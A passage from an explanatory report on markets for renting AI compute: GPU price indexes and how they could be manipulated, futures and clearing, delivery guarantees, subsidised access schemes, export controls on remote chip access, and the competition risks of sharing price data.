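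- On the electronic platform, the exchange charges members $3.65 per contract and everyone else $5.50.
- Traders can also agree on deals of five or more contracts privately, if they report them within 15 minutes.

With a 36-month schedule, the first set of contracts would have run to September 2029 if trading had begun in October 2026 as planned. By then, fewer neoclouds may be renting out H100s, which would give each remaining supplier more influence on the index.

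CME's notice doesn't include the formula for the final settlement price, leaving it to the rulebook chapter for each contract (1045 for the H100 and 1047 for the B200). The formula affects how much someone could gain by manipulating the index. Moving the index for one day would yield the full gain if the contract settles on that day's value, but only a twenty-first as much if it settles on the average of, say, 21 daily values.

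Trading in AI compute futures hasn't started. The CFTC has extended its review by at least 60 days, which rules out a launch before early 2027, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026). The regulator worried mainly that rental prices are hard to see and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them.

### What one high price does to three kinds of average

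Suppose an index uses three trades: 400,000 GPU-hours at $2.00, 80,000 at $2.20 and 20,000 at $3.00. The simple mean of the three prices is $2.40, and the median is $2.20. The volume-weighted mean, which weights each price by the hours sold, is $2.072.

Now a trader who owns 1,000 contracts causes the last price to rise from $3.00 to $3.60. The table shows the trader's gain if the change lasts through settlement.

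| Method | Index before | Index after | Gain on 1,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | $2.40 | $2.60 | $146,000 |
| Volume-weighted mean | $2.072 | $2.096 | $17,520 |
| Median | $2.20 | $2.20 | $0 |

The simple mean does worst because the smallest trade counts as much as the largest. The trader could move it just as far with one GPU-hour at $3.60, 60 cents above the normal price, as with 20,000. However, no large supplier can dominate the simple mean, and a provider can calculate it from posted rates without knowing how much anyone sold.

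With a volume-weighted mean, the trader has to overpay on real quantities. Paying an extra 60 cents an hour on 20,000 hours costs $12,000, so the gain of $17,520 leaves a profit of $5,520. In general, overpaying by *d* dollars an hour on *v* hours costs an extra *d* × *v*. If the index covers *V* hours in total, it rises by *d* × *v* / *V*, and a futures position of *P* hours gains *P* times that amount. The gain exceeds the cost only if *P* is larger than *V*, whatever the values of *d* and *v*.

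In the example, *V* is 500,000 hours, or about 685 contracts, so a trader with 1,000 contracts can profit but one with 600 can't. Keeping every trader's position below the volume in the index would therefore make overpaying in honest-looking trades unprofitable, unless the buyer and seller were affiliates, because the overpayment would then stay within the same group. Volume weighting also gives the largest supplier the most power over the index. In this case, the $2.00 seller has 80% of the weight.

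The median is the safest measure in the table only because the trader controlled the highest price. If the trader instead persuaded the middle supplier to charge $3.00, the median would rise from $2.20 to $3.00 and the trader would gain $584,000, compared with about $195,000 under the simple mean and $93,440 under the volume-weighted mean. With more suppliers, neighbouring prices are usually closer together, and no single supplier can move the median past the next price. A five-member panel like Pulse's therefore offers much less protection than a 15-member one. The median also reacts slowly to real changes, because up to half of the suppliers can raise their prices sharply before it moves much.

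### How suppliers could move the index, and what would stop them

The CFTC's request for comment describes three ways a supplier might influence a settlement price. The supplier could change its posted rate, move capacity to or from a venue whose trades the index counts, or trade (or refuse to trade) while the index provider is collecting prices.

A neocloud that has sold futures to hedge its rental income gains on them when the reference price falls. If it has no GPUs free, it can cut its posted rate without giving any customer a discount. CF Benchmarks' filters would allow a large cut if it came in stages. For example, if every supplier posts $2.50, one with a quarter of the index weight could drop its rate to $1.70 in one hour and $1.15 in the next. Both cuts would pass because each is smaller than 33% and $1.15 is still within 60% of the median. The index would fall by about 34 cents,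 worth roughly $246,000 on 1,000 contracts of CME's size.

An index provider can defend against false prices by counting a posted rate only if a customer could rent at that rate. CF Benchmarks' draft doesn't specify whether a sold-out supplier's price counts. The provider could check availability by renting a few GPUs at random times, so that a supplier posting a false price would have to honour it or be removed from the index. Averaging prices over a month also helps, because a supplier is likely to have free capacity at some point in the month and would have to sell it at the false price.

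A supplier can also try to gain influence over the reference price by posting more listings. CF Benchmarks removes duplicates and accepts marketplace listings only for machines that the operator has verified. SemiAnalysis uses a simpler method and limits each supplier to one price, but this gives a supplier with eight GPUs the same weight as one with 8,000 unless SemiAnalysis adjusts the weights.

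Steering capacity is harder to stop because every price in the index can be genuine. In the three-trade example, suppose the largest seller takes its 400,000 hours off the venue and sells them privately, still at $2.00. The simple mean rises to $2.60 and the volume-weighted mean to $2.36. The median also rises to $2.60, halfway between the two remaining prices. On 1,000 contracts, these changes are worth $146,000, $210,240 and $292,000 respectively. None of the three averages protects against this, and neither do outlier filters, because the remaining prices haven't changed.

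An index provider could respond by requiring its contributors to report all their trades, including private ones. It could also refuse to publish a price when volume drops suddenly or too few sellers remain. But large suppliers may stay out of the index if they have to disclose their private contracts, and a strict minimum volume would leave the market without a current price when trading is thin. The CFTC has also raised the idea of requiring the derivatives exchange to have an information-sharing agreement with every venue and supplier whose prices feed the index. Surveillance staff could then see that the seller had moved its capacity and check whether it held futures.

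Manipulation through trades during the collection period requires other defences. Excluding deals between affiliates would address the cheapest method, in which two companies under the same owner trade at an artificial price. A longer collection period would make the manipulator spend more. Survey respondents can distort the price without trading, as natural-gas traders did when they reported false prices to index publishers. Asking for contracts or invoices, and comparing the buyer's answer with the seller's, would make false reporting harder.

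Some people also favour keeping the method secret as a defence against manipulation. A supplier that doesn't know its weight or the filter's limits can't plan a move as precisely as in the CF Benchmarks example. But large suppliers could probably learn a lot about the method by changing their prices and watching the index, which an ordinary hedger can't do. Secrecy also hides mistakes and favouritism by the index provider. A published method with an availability check seems safer than a secret one, as long as the panel is broad enough that knowing the rules doesn't much help a supplier distort the index.

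### Has anyone manipulated a compute index?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone manipulating a compute index. The CFTC's three tactics are concerns about what could happen, and the agency doesn't accuse anyone in its request for comment. The documented weaknesses can hurt hedgers even if everyone is honest. Indexes for the same chip have differed by more than the manipulation in the example would move them, posted prices have stayed flat while contract prices rose, and at least one provider has restated its historical data.

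The clean record is weak evidence that the indexes are safe, because most of them have existed for less than two years and little money has depended on them. More money is beginning to depend on them through Helix's H100 contract and the compute contracts on Kalshi. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has questioned why the CFTC is taking so long to review CME's contract when Kalshi already offers something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*).

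Manipulation might also go unnoticed. To detect it, someone would have to compare each supplier's prices and trades with its futures positions. Index providers hold some of the price and trade data, and exchanges hold the data on futures positions. An outside researcher has neither for the closed indexes, and could easily mistake a manipulated price for another difference between Ornn's and Silicon Data's prices.

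## Who makes sure that capacity is delivered and paid for?

A buyer who has found GPUs at a fair price still faces two risks. The GPUs may arrive late, perform badly or never arrive, and one of the parties may fail to pay what it owes. Tests, refunds and spare machines reduce the delivery risk, while deposits, margin and clearing houses reduce the payment risk. Both problems often occur together, because a supplier that has run out of money can't keep its GPUs running or compensate its customers.

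### How SF Compute tests a cluster

SF Compute's *Cluster Requirements* lists the tests a supplier's machines must pass before customers can buy time on them. The main test is a burn-in, which runs the hardware at full load to expose faults. Each server runs for up to 24 hours, then the whole cluster runs together for one to five days, usually two.

The cluster fails if there is any uncorrectable memory error, or if any GPU slows down because of heat or drops out during the run. Each port on the network between servers must reach at least 95% of its rated speed. The supplier must repair whatever fails and repeat that stage, and the customer countersigns a certificate at the end. SF Compute checks the results itself.

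Contracts cite a fixed version of these requirements, so SF Compute can't change the standard halfway through a rental. After a manual review, it can still accept a cluster that misses a requirement. Since SF Compute also runs clusters for investors, it sometimes judges hardware it manages.

A burn-in only shows that a cluster worked at the start. Crusoe, a cloud company that promotes its own testing, cites measurements by Pinckney and colleagues of how often clusters fail. The average time between failures was about 47 days with 8 GPUs and 8 hours with 1,024. Failures therefore seem to rise roughly in proportion to the number of GPUs, and if they do, a 100-GPU cluster would have one about every four days. SF Compute therefore requires suppliers to have technicians on site around the clock, respond within 30 minutes and stock spares of the parts that fail most.

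### Refunds, replacements and disputes

SF Compute protects sellers from non-payment by making buyers pay in advance. Under its terms of service, a customer pays by card or from a funded account, and placing an order puts a hold on the full cost. This resembles escrow, in which an independent agent keeps the buyer's money until the seller has met agreed conditions, except that the marketplace holds the money itself and decides whether the buyer gets any of it back.

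When a node breaks, SF Compute tries to replace it with a working one and otherwise refunds the purchase, according to *Instance Types*, an older page of its documentation. The customer can spend the refund on another node, but the price may have risen since the original purchase. The terms of service add deadlines. For example, if a node fails on March 10, the customer must file a claim by April 7 or lose it, and may wait until May 30 for a decision.

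The refund covers fees only. SF Compute's terms exclude lost business and the cost of replacement services, and they cap its total liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A customer who disagrees with a decision must email the company and give it 120 days to resolve the matter. After that, a single arbitrator at JAMS, a private US arbitration service, can make a binding decision. A one-month rental would be over by then, so arbitration could only provide money for the missing GPU time.

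These terms look fairly generous next to some alternatives. DigitalOcean, which rents out its own GPUs, gives customers only 24 hours to report downtime in writing, according to its *GPU Droplet Service-Level Agreement (SLA)*. Nvidia runs a service that introduces customers to cloud suppliers, but NVIDIA's *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions* exclude any responsibility for how either side behaves and even release Nvidia from users' claims over collusion by others on the platform.

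Buyers can pay in advance for a week or a month of compute, but few could pay upfront for a three-year reservation, so the supplier depends on the buyer's credit. If the market price falls well below the agreed price, a struggling buyer may abandon the contract and leave the supplier to rent out the GPUs for less. Lenders know this, and Architect Financial Technologies (2026) notes that they back few deals without a large, creditworthy customer on the contract. Smaller buyers would benefit if someone with stronger credit guaranteed their payments.

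### How a clearing house handles a missed payment

A derivative involves only money, but either side can still fail to pay. In May 2026 the trading firm FalconX announced what it called the first privately negotiated swap on the price of compute, with the entrepreneur Robert Leshner on the other side. In such a swap, one party pays a fixed price per GPU-hour and the other pays the index price. Cahill points out that the customer takes the risk that the dealer won't pay. If the dealer failed, a customer who was owed money would have to claim it alongside the dealer's other creditors.

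A clearing house removes each side's dependence on the other by buying from the seller and selling to the buyer at the same price. It therefore has no stake in whether prices rise or fall, as long as everyone pays.

Before it takes on a trade, the clearing house collects initial margin, a deposit against future losses. Most traders go through a clearing member, usually a bank or broker, which has to pay if its customer doesn't. Suppose, for simplicity, that a neocloud is itself a member and sells 100 futures of 730 GPU-hours each at $2.50 per GPU-hour. The clearing house asks for 40 cents per GPU-hour, or $29,200 in total.

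The clearing house marks positions to market every day, revaluing them at the latest price and collecting the day's losses in cash. If the price rises to $2.60, the neocloud pays $7,300, which the clearing house passes to the buyer. Losses therefore can't build up unnoticed until the contract ends.

Now suppose the neocloud keeps paying until the price reaches $2.70, then stops. The clearing house takes over its position but can't close it until the price is $3.20. That 50-cent rise creates a loss of $36,500, which the clearing house covers from several sources in a set order. The order below is typical, though details vary and the amounts are illustrative.

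| Source of money | Amount used | Loss still to cover |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's initial margin | $29,200 | $7,300 |
| The defaulter's payment into a shared default fund | $3,000 | $4,300 |
| The clearing house's own capital | $2,000 | $2,300 |
| Other members' payments into the fund | $2,300 | $0 |

The buyer receives its full gain of $51,100, including the $14,600 already paid through the daily payments. If the fund ran out, most clearing houses could demand more from their surviving members. Those members have a strong interest in high margins for everyone else, while the exchange, which earns fees on volume, would prefer margins low enough to attract traders.

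The right margin for compute is hard to choose. Ornn's H100 index rose 63% in one month. If that rise was spread evenly, it comes to about 2.4% per trading day, which a 16% deposit like the neocloud's would easily absorb. But an index that lags behind a shortage may catch up in a single jump, and compute indexes are too new to show how large such jumps get.

Daily payments can also strain a company whose hedge is sound. When prices rise, the neocloud loses money on its futures and should earn more from its GPUs. But the higher rent may arrive weeks after the margin call, and it won't arrive at all if the GPUs have broken down or are already rented out at a fixed price.

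### One default under four arrangements

Suppose a buyer has agreed to rent 100 GPUs for 730 hours at $2.50 per GPU-hour, a total of $182,500. The seller defaults before the rental starts, when the market price is $3.20. Replacement capacity costs $233,600, which is $51,100 more. The table shows what the buyer pays if it can find a replacement.

| Arrangement | Buyer's total cost | Who bears the extra $51,100 |
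|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, nothing paid in advance | $233,600 | The buyer, unless it recovers money from the seller |
| No guarantee, full payment in advance | Up to $416,100 | The buyer, who may also lose its $182,500 |
| Escrow | $233,600 | The buyer |
| Cash-settled futures bought at $2.50 | $182,500 | Traders who sold futures |
| Physically settled cleared contract | $182,500 | The seller's margin, then the default fund |

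With *no guarantee*, how much the buyer can recover depends largely on why the seller defaulted. A seller that took a better offer may have enough money to be worth suing, but a bankrupt one may be able to pay little.

*Escrow* returns the buyer's $182,500 but doesn't pay for the price increase. The agent could also hold a deposit from the seller, and 70 cents per GPU-hour would have been enough here. That is 28% of the contract's value, a lot of cash for a neocloud that has borrowed heavily to buy its chips.

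The *cash-settled futures* pay the buyer $51,100 because the price rose, whether or not the seller delivers. That makes them imperfect insurance against default. If the seller had delivered and the price had fallen to $1.80, the buyer would have lost $51,100 on the futures while still paying $2.50 for the GPUs. A buyer who wants to rely on futures is better off renting at the market price, as the AI company did in the earlier hedging example. It can then replace a failed supplier and stay within its budget, if a suitable cluster is available. If none is, a startup that has to finish training a model by June will have the $51,100 but no GPUs to train on.

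Under a *physically settled cleared contract*, the clearing house would owe the buyer actual capacity. If the seller defaulted, the clearing house could rent replacement capacity at $3.20 and take the extra cost from the seller's margin. But if it couldn't find any either, it would have to pay cash, and the buyer would be no better off than with the futures. No such contract for compute appears to be trading yet.

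### Why replacement capacity is hard to guarantee

A clearing house for oil can draw on storage tanks, but GPU-hours can't be stored, so whoever promises replacements needs machines that are free at the right time. Keeping 100 GPUs idle for a month costs $182,500 in lost rent at $2.50 per GPU-hour. If 20 contracts of the same size share that reserve, it adds 5% to the price of each, but it covers only one failure at a time. Late delivery also does more damage than it would in oil, because lost hours can't be recovered. A one-month rental that starts two weeks late loses almost half its hours, whereas a late oil cargo still arrives in full.

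Guaranteeing delivery also affects a marketplace's neutrality. A marketplace that guarantees 100 GPUs at $2.50 loses money when prices rise, and if it buys spare capacity to protect itself, it loses money when prices fall. Either way, it holds a trading position, which a purely neutral marketplace shouldn't have. It can avoid this by promising only refunds, as SF Compute mostly does, but then the buyer bears the price risk.

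Chips also age during long contracts. Cahill warns that by 2030 an H100-hour may be worth much less or have no meaningful rental market. A contract that runs that long has to specify whether the seller may deliver a newer chip instead, and how many hours of it count as one H100-hour. If the ratio is too generous to sellers, they will all deliver the newer chip, and if it's too strict, they'll look for the oldest H100s that still qualify. Sellers generally deliver the cheapest thing the contract allows, so buyers should expect only the minimum standard.

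Finally, a replacement needs the same kind of network as the original, and even an identical cluster elsewhere may require the buyer to move its data. SF Compute asks suppliers for at least 4 terabytes of shared storage per GPU, and for a cluster of 2,048 GPUs the minimum internet connection is 125 megabits per second per GPU. At that speed, a customer with full storage would need about three days to copy everything. Renting 100 replacement GPUs during that time, at $3.20 an hour each, would cost almost $23,000. SF Compute's requirements don't ensure that a cluster is near the buyer either, because data centers in many regions could meet its required response time of under 50 milliseconds to Amazon's or Cloudflare's storage.

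Cahill argues that "delivery" should mean exclusive access to capacity that the buyer can verify, not just a promise of best efforts. Cahill suggests grades such as "Grade A H200, U.S. East", each with a defined chip, region, network, performance level and testing method. Narrow grades would make replacement capacity more useful to buyers. They would also leave fewer suppliers able to deliver, so a company with most of the spare capacity in a grade could charge very high prices to sellers who need it to meet their contracts.

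### Turning a futures position into GPUs

An exchange for physical is a compromise between cash and delivery. Two traders privately swap their futures positions for a deal in the real good. Say a buyer holds 100 futures bought at $2.50, and the price is now $3.20. It finds a supplier that has sold 100 futures and has a suitable cluster, and they agree that the cluster's fast network is worth 15 cents above the futures price. They close their futures at $3.20 and sign a rental contract at $3.35. The buyer's gain of 70 cents on the futures reduces its effective price to $2.65 per GPU-hour, or $193,450 for the month.

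Deals like this could also keep futures prices close to real rents. If futures traded far above rents, suppliers would sell futures and offer their GPUs for exchange, which would push the futures price down. Greenberg, quoted by Kutler, says that "the possibility of physical delivery" keeps prices in check in other futures markets, but that this is harder with compute, partly because compute varies so much. A cash-settled contract has no such check and depends entirely on its index.

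Architect plans to offer these exchanges through a network called ComputeConnect. Suppliers would respond to delivery requests, and the network would publish standard price differences for chip models, memory and locations. Whoever sets those differences will decide how much more a better cluster earns, so suppliers will want a say in setting them.

Once the two sides have closed their futures, the clearing house normally has nothing left to guarantee, and the buyer depends on the supplier again. Architect is relying on Compute Desk's Compute Clear system for that stage. The announcement says the system "guarantees the operational integrity of compute delivery" but doesn't specify who would pay if a cluster failed.

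### What Compute Desk has built

Compute Desk raised $45 million in a first funding round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners in November 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026) describes three products: price indexes, a venue for negotiating capacity contracts, and Compute Clear. Compute Clear tests and grades clusters and monitors them while customers use them, and its design includes margin and escrow.

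It is unclear how much of Compute Clear is in use. Motive Partners, an investor in Compute Desk, says it is already settling physical deals. Compute Desk's announcement describes a rollout to exchanges and their clearing houses. The company reissued the announcement the same day, after removing references to third parties from the part about physical settlement. Nexithon concludes that, until Compute Desk discloses volumes, activity should be seen as probably early and limited. That seems right, since the clearest claim of use comes from an investor.

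Despite its name, it is unclear whether Compute Clear is a clearing house in the sense used here. Testing a cluster can show that a supplier has failed to deliver, but covering the buyer's loss takes capital. If prices rose by 70 cents per GPU-hour, replacing 10,000 GPUs for a year would cost an extra $61 million, more than Compute Desk's funding round. A guarantee on that scale would need large deposits from suppliers or the backing of an established clearing house.

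Nodal Clear, which is registered with the CFTC and already clears power, gas and environmental contracts, could guarantee payments. But according to Nodal Exchange (2026), the planned compute futures will settle financially against Compute Desk's indexes, so Nodal Clear would not guarantee that GPUs are delivered. According to Markets Media's *Ornn Compute Raises $33M Seed Round*, ICE would also clear futures and options on Ornn's index.

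The startup Pluto wants to run both an exchange and a clearing house for compute. In an undated Y Combinator post, *Pluto commoditizing compute*, the company says the CFTC has deemed its applications "materially complete", which is an early step and not an approval.

As of early December 2026, buyers can use SF Compute's tests and refunds, and traders can buy and sell cash-settled contracts on GPU prices. Kalshi's contracts and Architect's perpetual futures, which have no expiry date and trade on Architect's Bermuda exchange, are both open, as The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures* reported in July. *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) says that the trading company Perpetuals.com announced four quarterly cash-settled contracts in December for a venue regulated in the EU. The US futures from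 CME, ICE, Nodal and Architect are still only planned, as is ComputeConnect. Of all these contracts, only those exchanged through ComputeConnect would end with the buyer receiving GPUs.

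## Could an intermediary coordinate access to compute as well as trade in it?

Under every contract described so far, GPUs go to whoever agrees on a price. But some researchers can't pay the market price, and governments want to keep certain companies away from advanced chips no matter how much they would pay. An intermediary that deals with many suppliers could pool capacity for researchers and check customers before they get access. It could also gather market data that no single company has. Each of these jobs would give it power or confidential information that an ordinary broker doesn't have.

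### Sharing capacity among users who can't outbid companies

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives US researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF, with help from over 25 private partners.

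Those partners donate what they supply. TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026) reports that Nvidia, for example, offers researchers at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs in each server, that minimum comes to about 23,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $56,000 at $2.40 each. Because nobody pays, the machines are allocated by application rather than by price, in a monthly cycle according to Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), a vendor's blog post.

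NSF has now hired the San Diego Supercomputer Center as NAIRR's permanent coordinator. The center will run NAIRR's operations with the Texas Advanced Computing Center for $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, enough to rent only about 330 H100s, so NAIRR will still depend on donors and government agencies for its capacity.

NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the coordinator from using the award to buy or run the hardware that researchers use, or to hold the competitions that decide which resources join. This should stop it from building its own cluster with the award and sending applicants there. But both centers already operate large computing systems, so they aren't entirely disinterested. Users get an elected forum, and donors also have some influence because their technical staff help allocate what they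 give.

NSF is also funding regional hubs, starting with ten, through a separate $100 million program, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission pays its suppliers, which bid an hourly price for each type of chip. The lowest qualified bid sets the rate, and other bidders can join if they match it. In the first round, in January 2025, the average rate was ₹115.85 per GPU-hour, or about $1.34. Startups, universities and public bodies apply through a national portal, and the government covers up to 40% of the cost.

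By late 2025 the government counted about 38,000 GPUs in the scheme, at an average subsidized price of around ₹65 an hour. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced another 20,000 in February 2026. These totals are what suppliers have agreed to provide, which may be more than users have received. The average price covers weaker chips as well as H100s, so it isn't comparable with H100 rents elsewhere.

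Matching the lowest bid saves public money, but it gives suppliers no reward for a faster network or better support. A fixed rate also becomes less attractive to them when market rents rise, as they did in early 2026. The scheme doesn't spread capacity evenly either. In 2025 the government allocated 4,096 H100s, more than a tenth of the 38,000 GPUs, to one startup, Sarvam, for six months to build an Indian language model.

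Pooling can save money even without a subsidy. Suppose 16 universities each need 100 GPUs on average, with a standard deviation of 40. If demand follows a bell curve, each university needs about 166 GPUs to cover its demand 95% of the time, or 2,650 in total. A shared pool would need only about 1,860, because some universities are usually quiet when others are busy. The saving shrinks if everyone is busy at once, such as before a big conference deadline.

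When access is free, applicants have an incentive to ask for more than they need. A coordinator could instead give each research group a budget of credits and let groups bid with them. Feeding America, a US network of food banks, has distributed donated food this way since 2005. Bids would show which groups need a cluster urgently without favoring those with the most cash, although someone would still have to decide how many credits each group gets.

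### From cloud oversight to export control

The idea that compute suppliers should check their customers predates the current rules. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues proposed four jobs for cloud companies: protecting AI models and data centers, keeping records for policymakers, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by refusing or ending service. They argued that a cloud company can often use information it already holds to estimate how much computation a customer has used and to tell whether the customer is training or running a model, without reading the customer's code or data.

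US policy was then moving in the same direction. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the department had finished the cloud rule.

The US rules that now matter most are export controls. Until November 2026, they covered shipping chips but generally not renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. It confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best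 chips could therefore rent them in another country.

BIS tightened its position in stages. In January 2026 it set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. The rule in the Federal Register requires the buyer to use "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorized remote access. Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* adds that exporters must give BIS lists of intended remote users in China and seven other places. In May, BIS confirmed that the licensing requirement for chips depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese firm's overseas subsidiary needs a license too (CM Trade Law, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). By August the US government was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 drew attention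 to the practice (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

The rental rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a license if they know a data center will use the chips to supply significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data center can't avoid it by renting to a reseller that it knows will serve a Chinese company.

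"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed that BIS uses, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, or 95 eight-GPU servers. This limit applies to much smaller projects than the 2023 executive order did. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

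The duty continues after the chips arrive. A data center that later starts serving a Chinese company above the limit needs a license for that change of use. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, and may face export restrictions if it doesn't. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media. Whoever checks a customer may therefore have to know what the customer is running as well as who owns it.

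The CFTC raised a related question about derivatives in August 2026, asking whether compute markets pose greater risks of money laundering or hidden customer identity than older commodity markets, and what difficulties futures brokers would face in checking for them. These checks can't serve as export controls for cash-settled futures, which don't give anyone access to a GPU. They would matter more if traders could exchange futures for real capacity, as Architect plans, because brokers would then have to comply with export controls as well.

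The CFTC also asked how to protect customers, including retail investors, who trade contracts on a "geopolitically sensitive commodity". The November rule shows why it might worry. If Chinese tenants have to leave data centers in Southeast Asia, the freed capacity could lower rents there, and traders who knew about the rule early would have had an advantage.

### Does a broker see enough to check a customer?

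BIS expects data centers, foreign chip factories and chip exporters to investigate their customers. It doesn't mention brokers or marketplaces in its summary of the rule. A broker could still face penalties for knowingly helping someone break the rule, but it seems to have no duty to screen customers for a rental it only arranges.

A broker can see a customer's combined rentals from several suppliers, which no single supplier can. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 500 H100s from each of two unconnected neoclouds outside the United States. Each rental uses about 7.9 million units of processing performance, well under the limit, but together they use 15.8 million. A broker that arranged both would know the total, while neither supplier would. However, the rule counts use at a single data center or across data centers that share work as one system. Two separate rentals therefore appear to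 be allowed, and a broker that noticed them would not be obliged to tell anyone.

Other facts are out of the broker's reach. The table shows roughly what each kind of firm can see and do.

| Firm | Customer's identity | Total across suppliers | What the GPUs are doing | Power to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | The company that asked for quotes | Only deals it arranged | No | Before signing only |
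| Marketplace | Account holders | Only purchases on its venue | Only if it runs the machines | Sometimes |
| Cloud or data center | Direct customers, but perhaps not a reseller's | No | Partly | Yes |
| Clearing house for cash-settled futures | Members and some of their customers | Futures positions only | No | No GPUs involved |

Resale makes the job harder because a callable reservation on SF Compute's order book can pass to a new user with a minute's warning, which leaves no time to investigate who owns the new user. The operator would have to check ownership when the customer opens an account. SF Compute's rule against unauthorized resale limits competition but would also help it track who is using the machines, and an outsider couldn't easily tell which purpose the rule serves.

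Brokers and marketplaces could collect identity documents and spot customers who split their orders, but the data center would still have to check how customers use the chips, and it has the power to cut off their access.

### When sharing prices helps sellers more than buyers

An intermediary that combined data from many private contracts could tell a startup quoted $3.20 per GPU-hour that similar companies pay $2.60. But suppliers would also learn what their competitors charge, which can keep prices high in a market with few suppliers.

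Suppose a neocloud has 10,000 GPUs and rents out 8,000 of them at $2.60 an hour each. Cutting its price to $2.40 would cost it $1,600 an hour in revenue from existing customers. If the lower price filled the other 2,000 GPUs, they would bring in $4,800 an hour, so the cut would be profitable. But suppose a data service shows the new price to a rival, which matches it the same day. The neocloud then wins no new customers and loses the $1,600. Because it expects this, it leaves its price at $2.60.

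In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual suppliers of ready-mixed concrete actually charged, hoping to help buyers. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) found that prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year and concluded that the published figures had probably helped suppliers coordinate. The concrete market was local and had few sellers. The market for H100s has more sellers, but the market for a narrow grade, such as large H200 clusters in one region, may have just as few.

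The best-known recent US case involves RealPage, which sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords shared private lease data through the software, which helped them raise rents together. RealPage denied wrongdoing. That December, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month.

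RealPage and the Justice Department agreed to settle in November 2025, subject to a judge's approval. The company would stop using competitors' private data to calculate a landlord's rent, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that discouraged price cuts, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing, and the case ended without a ruling on whether the software was illegal. More than two dozen landlords separately agreed to pay over $141 million to settle tenants' claims.

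A compute index that publishes one average for everyone is quite different from RealPage's software, because buyers can see the figure too and nobody tells a neocloud what to charge. A tool that recommended prices to neoclouds, based on other neoclouds' private contracts, would be much closer to RealPage's. Data on how much of suppliers' capacity is in use or already committed may be riskier to share than prices, because a neocloud that knows its rivals are full can raise its price without fear of losing customers. The CFTC asked whether futures would change suppliers' willingness to disclose this capacity data.

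Old data is safer for competition but nearly useless for settling futures. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies offered some protection to health care surveys that met certain conditions, which other industries also used as a guide. An outside party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute to each figure, none with more than 25% of the weight. The agencies then withdrew the guidance as outdated. CF Benchmarks' draft H100 index also uses a minimum of five suppliers and a 25% cap, but would publish every hour. This is probably safe because the index uses only advertised prices, which competitors can already see. That reasoning would not apply to an index of recent private contracts. Its best protection would be to combine data from many suppliers, give buyers and sellers the result at the same time, and never reveal or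 hint at any one company's price.

### Should one coordinator do all of this?

A single coordinator would let customers prove their identity once instead of to every supplier, and its records would show when a company had split an order among several data centers. A larger pool of compute would also need less spare capacity. Electricity markets often rely on a single operator for similar reasons.

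The coordinator would also hold a dangerous amount of sensitive information. It would need to know which AI lab wants 5,000 GPUs, where and when, to spot split orders, and it would need the terms of private contracts to publish good prices. A firm with both could trade ahead of its customers or tip off a favored supplier, and a thief could steal all of it by breaking into one place. Mistakes would also do more harm, because a startup wrongly rejected by the only coordinator could not try another and might find no GPUs at all.

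The coordinator's income could also conflict with its duty to screen customers. Suppose it earns 2% on a six-month rental of 1,000 H100s at $2.40 per GPU-hour. The deal is worth about $10.5 million, so the coordinator would lose $210,000 by turning the customer away. BIS can fine violators up to twice the value of a transaction, which is $21 million here. If the coordinator were liable, it would expect to lose money on any customer with more than a 1% chance of leading to that fine. It might then refuse a harmless Malaysian startup with one Chinese investor. If it weren't liable, it would have little financial reason to refuse anyone.

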